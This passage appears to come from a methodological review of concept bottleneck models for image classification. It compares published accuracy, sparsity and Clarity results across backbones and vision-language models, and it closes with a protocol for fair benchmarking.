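Tapli and colleagues trained their non-linear bottleneck on ImageNet100 with every combination of four backbones and four vision-language models. The vision-language models supplied the target concept scores. Each column below is a backbone, and the first row gives the accuracy of a linear probe without a bottleneck:

| Source of concept scores | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
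|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (linear probe) | 91.30% | 92.72% | 94.10% | 96.56% |
| CLIP | 89.16% | 92.22% | 93.66% | 95.84% |
| SAIL | 85.56% | 89.28% | 88.40% | 93.56% |
| FLAIR | 87.00% | 89.68% | 90.08% | 93.84% |
| SigLIP | 90.12% | 91.74% | 93.68% | 96.14% |

For a given vision-language model, the best and worst backbones differ by 6.0 to 8.0 points. For a given backbone, the best and worst vision-language models differ by 2.6 to 5.3 points. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the choice of backbone matters more.

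Much of the backbone's effect is unrelated to concepts, since the linear probe also gains 5.3 points between ResNet-50 and Perception Encoder. Subtracting a bottleneck's accuracy from the probe's gives the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. With CLIP, this gap is 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 0.7 on Perception Encoder; with SAIL, it is 5.7 and 3.0. Changing the vision-language model alters the gap by 2.6 to 5.3 points, while changing the backbone alters it by only 0.8 to 2.7. Total accuracy is the right measure for choosing a classifier, but the gap is more useful for comparing ways of building a concept layer. A small gap is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful, especially here, because these models were trained partly to copy the probe's class scores.

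In their main comparison with earlier work, Tapli and colleagues set their best combination for each dataset against the accuracies published in the LaBo and LF-CBM papers:

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 81.00% | 86.82% | – | 83.97% |
| LF-CBM | 74.31% | 65.13% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| Tapli and colleagues' model | 86.73% | 92.50% | 54.64% | 81.56% |

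The new model used Perception Encoder on CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet, while LF-CBM used a ResNet-50 on the last two. On ImageNet, the new model makes 34% fewer errors than LF-CBM. But on ImageNet100, replacing ResNet-50 with Perception Encoder removed 62% of the errors when CLIP supplied the scores. The backbone alone could account for the whole improvement over LF-CBM. LF-CBM works with any backbone, so training it on Perception Encoder would have tested this. The comparison also omits the new model's NEC, although LF-CBM's results come from a layer with only 25 to 35 weights per class.

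The CUB result is harder to interpret. In the main text, Tapli and colleagues attribute it to a ResNet-18, but their supplement lists Perception Encoder as the best backbone for CUB. Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on CUB, which scored only 76.70% without a bottleneck.

### What the backbone has already learned

The result of a comparison can depend on the backbone even when every model uses the same one. In Srivastava and colleagues' CUB experiments, random concepts beat LF-CBM at NEC 5 with the ResNet-18 trained on CUB, but not with CLIP-RN50. Experiments with only the ResNet-18 would therefore lead to a different conclusion about whether LF-CBM beats random concepts than experiments with only CLIP-RN50.

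A backbone trained on the task's classes is still suitable for measuring how much accuracy a bottleneck loses. Srivastava and colleagues compared VLG-CBM at NEC 5 with the plain ResNet-18 on CUB and on Waterbirds, which pastes CUB's birds onto new backgrounds. VLG-CBM's accuracy was 0.9 points lower on CUB and the same on Waterbirds, at 69.83%. The accuracy result is clear, but the backbone's training on the bird species may explain much of it.

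### The number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues compared LaBo and LF-CBM at NEC 5 with CLIP-RN50, and LaBo did better only on CUB. The number of concepts may explain this exception, since LaBo usually has 10,000 phrases for CUB and LF-CBM has about 211. The embedding has 1,024 entries, so 211 linear scores must discard most of its directions, while 10,000 can preserve them all. On ImageNet, LF-CBM has about 4,500 concepts, which is enough to avoid this limit, and it beats LaBo by 29 points.

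If Srivastava and colleagues kept these usual settings, the CUB result is weak evidence that LaBo's phrases are better, because an equal NEC does not control for the number of candidate phrases. Training the same sparse layer on 211 randomly drawn LaBo phrases would show whether the result comes from the phrases themselves or from how many there are.

### Tuning

Srivastava and colleagues describe setting aside 10% of the training images, or 5% on Places365, to tune VLG-CBM, but they describe no similar tuning for the other models. Panousis and Marcos found that LF-CBM did not always converge in its default 1,000 training steps, and they also tried 5,000. Running a baseline with its published settings may therefore mean comparing a tuned model with one that has not converged.

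Giving every model identical settings can also be unfair. Tapli and colleagues used their full model's settings for the versions without the non-linear layer or without distillation. This isolates one change at a time, but the simpler versions might have done better with their own settings.

Panousis and Marcos tried three penalty strengths and two mixes of L1 and L2 for post-hoc CBMs. Accuracy and sparsity changed a lot, but the share of active concepts that were correct stayed at 10–11%, so poor tuning of the final layer probably does not explain that low share.

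### Is an equal NEC fair?

Comparing models at the same NEC is meant to control for sparsity, but Srivastava and colleagues had to change two of the models to do it. They gave LM4CV a smaller vocabulary and LaBo a sparse final layer.

The case for comparing models at the same average number of concepts per class is that a person reading an explanation then has the same number of concepts to check, on average, whichever model produced it. Someone who needs short explanations should know if a method can't predict accurately from five concepts per class. The published accuracy of a model that uses 10,000 concepts per class would be irrelevant to them.

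The argument against this control is that it evaluates altered models that no one proposed. At NEC 5, LM4CV has five phrases for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If concepts were strictly on or off, five of them could form only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a classifier could predict at most 32 classes. With equally many test images per class, its accuracy could not exceed 3.2%, even if all five concepts were perfect. LM4CV's graded scores allow finer distinctions, and it reached 3.77%. This result shows that five concepts are too few for 1,000 classes, but it can't be used to judge whether LM4CV chooses good phrases.

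Treating the two dense models differently is harder to defend than using an equal NEC. Srivastava and colleagues could have given LM4CV a few hundred phrases and a sparse layer, as they did for LaBo. LM4CV keeps its explanations short by reducing the number of phrases, which is a reason to include the version they tested. But the sparse version would show whether the phrases or the shared vocabulary caused the low accuracy.

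Plotting accuracy against NEC makes it easier to see how much a result depends on the chosen limit. On ImageNet, LM4CV's accuracy rises from 3.77% at NEC 5 to an average of 31.2% for NEC 10 to 30, and LaBo's rises from 24.27% to 49.8%, while VLG-CBM gains less than four points. A comparison at NEC 5 alone therefore shows LM4CV and LaBo at their least accurate. The curve also shows where one model overtakes another and how many concepts each model needs to reach a given accuracy.

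Srivastava and colleagues plot such curves for CIFAR-10, but only for VLG-CBM, LF-CBM and a random projection. Adding each method's published version as a separate point would show how much changing the final layer reduces its accuracy. For models with sparse layers, the curve takes little extra work to produce because GLM-SAGA already generates a series of layers with different sparsity, but LM4CV needs a new search for phrases at every point.

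### Combining the measures in one score

Accuracy and NEC leave out whether the listed concepts are correct. The Clarity score of Panousis and Marcos includes this as one of its three parts:

Clarity = 3 / (1/A + 1/S + 1/P)

A is class accuracy, S is the share of inactive concepts, and P is precision, the share of active concepts that are correct. An image with no active concepts counts as zero precision. For their best CUB model, A = 0.7748, S = 0.9660 and P = 0.5377, so

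Clarity = 3 / (1.291 + 1.035 + 1.860) = 0.717

They compared several kinds of CBM on CUB with the same ViT-L/14 backbone and the same 312 human-defined attributes as concepts. For models without a switch for each concept, such as LF-CBM, a concept counted as active if its contribution to the predicted class exceeded a threshold. Each row gives the setting with the highest Clarity:

| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Published Clarity |
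|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, trained on human labels | 61.7% | 0.936 | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 0.832 | 10.9% | 0.25 |
| LF-CBM | 70.1% | 0.962 | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Sparse-CBM, based on CLIP | 34.2% | 0.838 | 10.0% | 0.21 |
| On-off switches with CLIP similarities | 76.4% | 0.956 | 18.3% | 0.38 |
| On-off switches with a trained detector | 77.5% | 0.966 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The precision column is more informative with a baseline. When Panousis and Marcos set the standard CBM's threshold so low that 96% of concepts were active, its precision was 10.6%, so concepts picked at random would be correct about 10% of the time. Post-hoc CBM and Sparse-CBM do no better, and LF-CBM does only somewhat better. CLIP's similarities predict these attributes poorly, with an AUC of 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. On SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 attributes, the AUC was 0.734.

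These results may understate how well the label-free models do with their own concepts. Panousis and Marcos replaced the models' vocabularies because measuring precision requires human labels, and they acknowledge that some of the methods were designed for much larger vocabularies. Using the same vocabulary makes it easier to compare ways of scoring concepts, but it removes any advantage a method has in choosing them.

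The standard CBM's published Clarity score of 0.63 doesn't match the formula, because it is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision alone. With sparsity included, as it is for the best model, the score would be 0.71, nearly the same as that model's 0.72. Panousis and Marcos report a standard deviation of about 0.01 between repeated runs of another model, so a difference this small means little.

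The standard CBM and the model with a trained detector have almost equal corrected Clarity, but they differ in how accurately they describe and classify images. The standard CBM lists about 20 concepts per image, of which 65% are correct, and identifies the species 62% of the time. The model with a trained detector lists about 11 concepts, of which 54% are correct, and identifies the species 77% of the time. Someone who wants reliable descriptions may prefer the standard CBM, while someone who wants reliable classification may prefer the model with a trained detector.

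This trade-off is steeper when very few concepts are active. Using only the detector's four highest-scoring concepts for each image gave 80% precision but 23% class accuracy. With 64 concepts, precision fell to 38% and accuracy rose to 71%.

Clarity also doesn't count the concepts that the model misses. For one photograph of a cactus wren with 34 labelled attributes, the best model selected 12 concepts, six of them correctly. Its precision was 50%, but it found only 18% of the attributes. Selecting two concepts, one of them correctly, would have given the same precision. The size of the contributions doesn't matter either. In one example from the paper's user study, "belly color white" contributes 0.0013 and "bill color red" contributes 1.2227, but each counts as one active concept.

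### Does Clarity predict trust?

Panousis and Marcos tested their score with 50 people recruited online, who needed no knowledge of birds. Each person saw 30 of the 800 combinations of 100 CUB images and eight models. For each combination, they saw the active concepts and their contributions and rated whether the model had classified the image correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score was its average rating.

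Models with a trained detector had an average trust of 0.79, compared with −0.03 for those based on CLIP. Across the eight models, trust had these correlations with the other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.975 |
| Precision | 0.940 |
| Sparsity | 0.632 |
| Class accuracy | −0.468 |

Eight models are too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. A rough 95% interval for precision's correlation with trust runs from 0.70 to 0.99, which includes Clarity's 0.975. The models with a detector also had much higher Clarity and trust than those without one. Any measure that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with trust, even if it can't rank the models within them. Leaving sparsity out of Clarity gave the same correlation, 0.975, so the study provides no evidence that the sparsity term helps.

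Trusting a model's predictions is also different from judging correctly whether they are right. Panousis and Marcos report how confident people were that the predictions were correct, but not how often their judgements matched the actual outcome. With only eight models, the negative correlation between trust and accuracy could be chance, but it gives no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more. People may wrongly trust a model that lists true features of a bird but names the wrong species. The study therefore supports Clarity as a measure of how plausible explanations are, but provides much less evidence about whether they help people detect errors.

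### Synthetic tasks with a known rule

Real datasets rarely let researchers change one condition at a time. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on CBMs, 72 of which used CUB despite the problems with its labels. They built two synthetic benchmarks in which the rule that maps concepts to classes is known. Researchers can vary the concept list, the quality of its labels, how visible each concept is, and who corrects the scores.

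The first benchmark has pictures of robots of two fictional types. Nine body parts describe each robot, and a chosen rule determines its type from them. One important part, the foot, comes in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat. The models compared were:

- an ordinary CBM, or LF-CBM when the concept labels came from CLIP
- CEM, a concept embedding model
- ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution
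- ECBM, which learns concepts and classes together

The table gives accuracy before any correction and after replacing every uncertain concept score with its true value. The "annotators' list" contains only the six foot shapes that appeared in training:

| Model | True concepts: before / after | Annotators' list: before / after | Annotators' list with CLIP labels: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
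| CBM or LF-CBM | 84.5% / 92.0% | 77.6% / 85.7% | 71.9% / 53.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% / 89.2% | 85.8% / 87.6% | 84.8% / 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% / 90.2% | 86.1% / 86.1% | 82.1% / 73.8% |
| ECBM | 87.3% / 91.0% | 74.0% / 84.3% | 83.8% / 72.9% |

The ranking depends on both the concept list and the corrections. With the true concepts, ECBM is the most accurate before corrections and the ordinary CBM afterwards. With the annotators' list, ECBM comes last. With CLIP's labels, CEM comes first and LF-CBM last, both before and after corrections. Some gaps are small compared with the variation between ten runs. An ordinary network without concepts scored 88%, which the CBM beats only with the true concepts and corrections.

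Because the rule is known, Skirzyński and colleagues could trace the CBM's lower accuracy with the annotators' list to the foot shapes missing from that list. These shapes occur in 40% of the test robots. Even with every concept on the list corrected, the CBM was right on 77% of the robots with these shapes and 92% of the others. With the true concepts, it was right on 91% of the robots with these shapes and 93% of the others.

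They also investigated why corrections harmed the models trained on automated labels. They rounded each model's own scores to 0 or 1 instead of entering the true values. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though this corrected nothing. They conclude that the models relied on information leaked through the exact scores, which any replacement removes. But a final layer trained on graded scores may handle zeros and ones badly even without leakage, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. It does show that the harm came from changing the form of the scores, not from the true values. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

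The source of the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's gave only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Two papers could therefore use equally accurate corrections and report different gains from them.

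In the second benchmark, models check 9 × 9 Sudoku boards. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are satisfied. A model may leave uncertain boards to a person but must be right on 99% of the boards it decides. The measure is

work saved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts a person checks

With sharp images and no human help, the CBM saved 80% of the work, CEM 73% and an ordinary network only 3%. When a person checked every concept on the uncertain boards, the CBM's figure fell to 75% and CEM's rose to 86%. With blurred images, the CBM saved more than CEM both without human help (59% compared with 36%) and with it (67% compared with 53%). The standard errors for these two models reach about 12 points, so their order is uncertain, but all the concept models saved far more work than the ordinary network.

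Small concept errors add up quickly in this task. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, 24% of boards have at least one error. If each is wrong 3% of the time, 56% do. Average concept accuracy would not show this difference clearly, because it would only fall from 99% to 97%.

Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks to diagnose models, not rank them. The tasks are much simpler than real ones, and of the five label-free bottlenecks discussed here, they tested only LF-CBM. CLIP may also label drawings of robots less accurately than photographs. The results are most useful for finding conditions that a comparison on real images should control.

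### A protocol for comparing bottlenecks

The purpose of a comparison determines what it must keep fixed. To compare two ways of scoring concepts, researchers should give both the same concept list. To compare complete methods, they should let each method choose its own list, then pair each bottleneck with a random projection of the same size. For example, bottlenecks with 211 and 662 concepts need two random projections, because a single one would favour the larger bottleneck.

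| Stage | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Use the same backbone and the same embeddings for every model. | Changing the backbone altered accuracy by 6 to 8 points on ImageNet100. |
| Fix | Include a backbone that has not been trained on the task's classes. | A backbone trained on CUB put random concepts ahead of LF-CBM. |
| Fix | Use the same concept list to compare scoring methods, and report the number of concepts after filtering. | More concepts can preserve more of the embedding, and a missing concept can change the ranking. |
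| Fix | Train final layers with the same solver over the same range of NEC, and also test each method as published. | The first comparison equalises the reading burden, and the second shows what changing the method costs. |
| Fix | Allow the same number of tuning trials, use the same validation images, and check that training has converged. | LF-CBM's default number of steps was not always enough. |
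| Run | Train a linear probe on the same backbone. | The difference from the probe is the accuracy that the bottleneck costs. |
| Run | Train a final layer on a random projection with as many concepts as the bottleneck, at the same NEC. | This shows how much accuracy is possible without meaningful concepts. |
| Run | Repeat the full method with random words, matched in number and length and put through the same filters or search. | This shows whether accuracy depends on the vocabulary. |
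| Run | When testing corrections, also replace each score with the model's own rounded answer. | This separates the effect of correcting a concept from the effect of changing the form of its score. |
| Report | Plot accuracy against NEC for all models and baselines, with the variation over several runs. | Rankings can change with NEC, and small leads may be chance. |
| Report | Give the precision and recall of the active concepts on human-labelled images, beside the precision of randomly chosen concepts. | A model can be accurate while listing wrong concepts, and precision alone ignores missed ones. |
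| Report | Give accuracy, sparsity and precision separately, even when combining them in one score. | Two models with a Clarity of about 0.71 differed by 16 points in class accuracy. |
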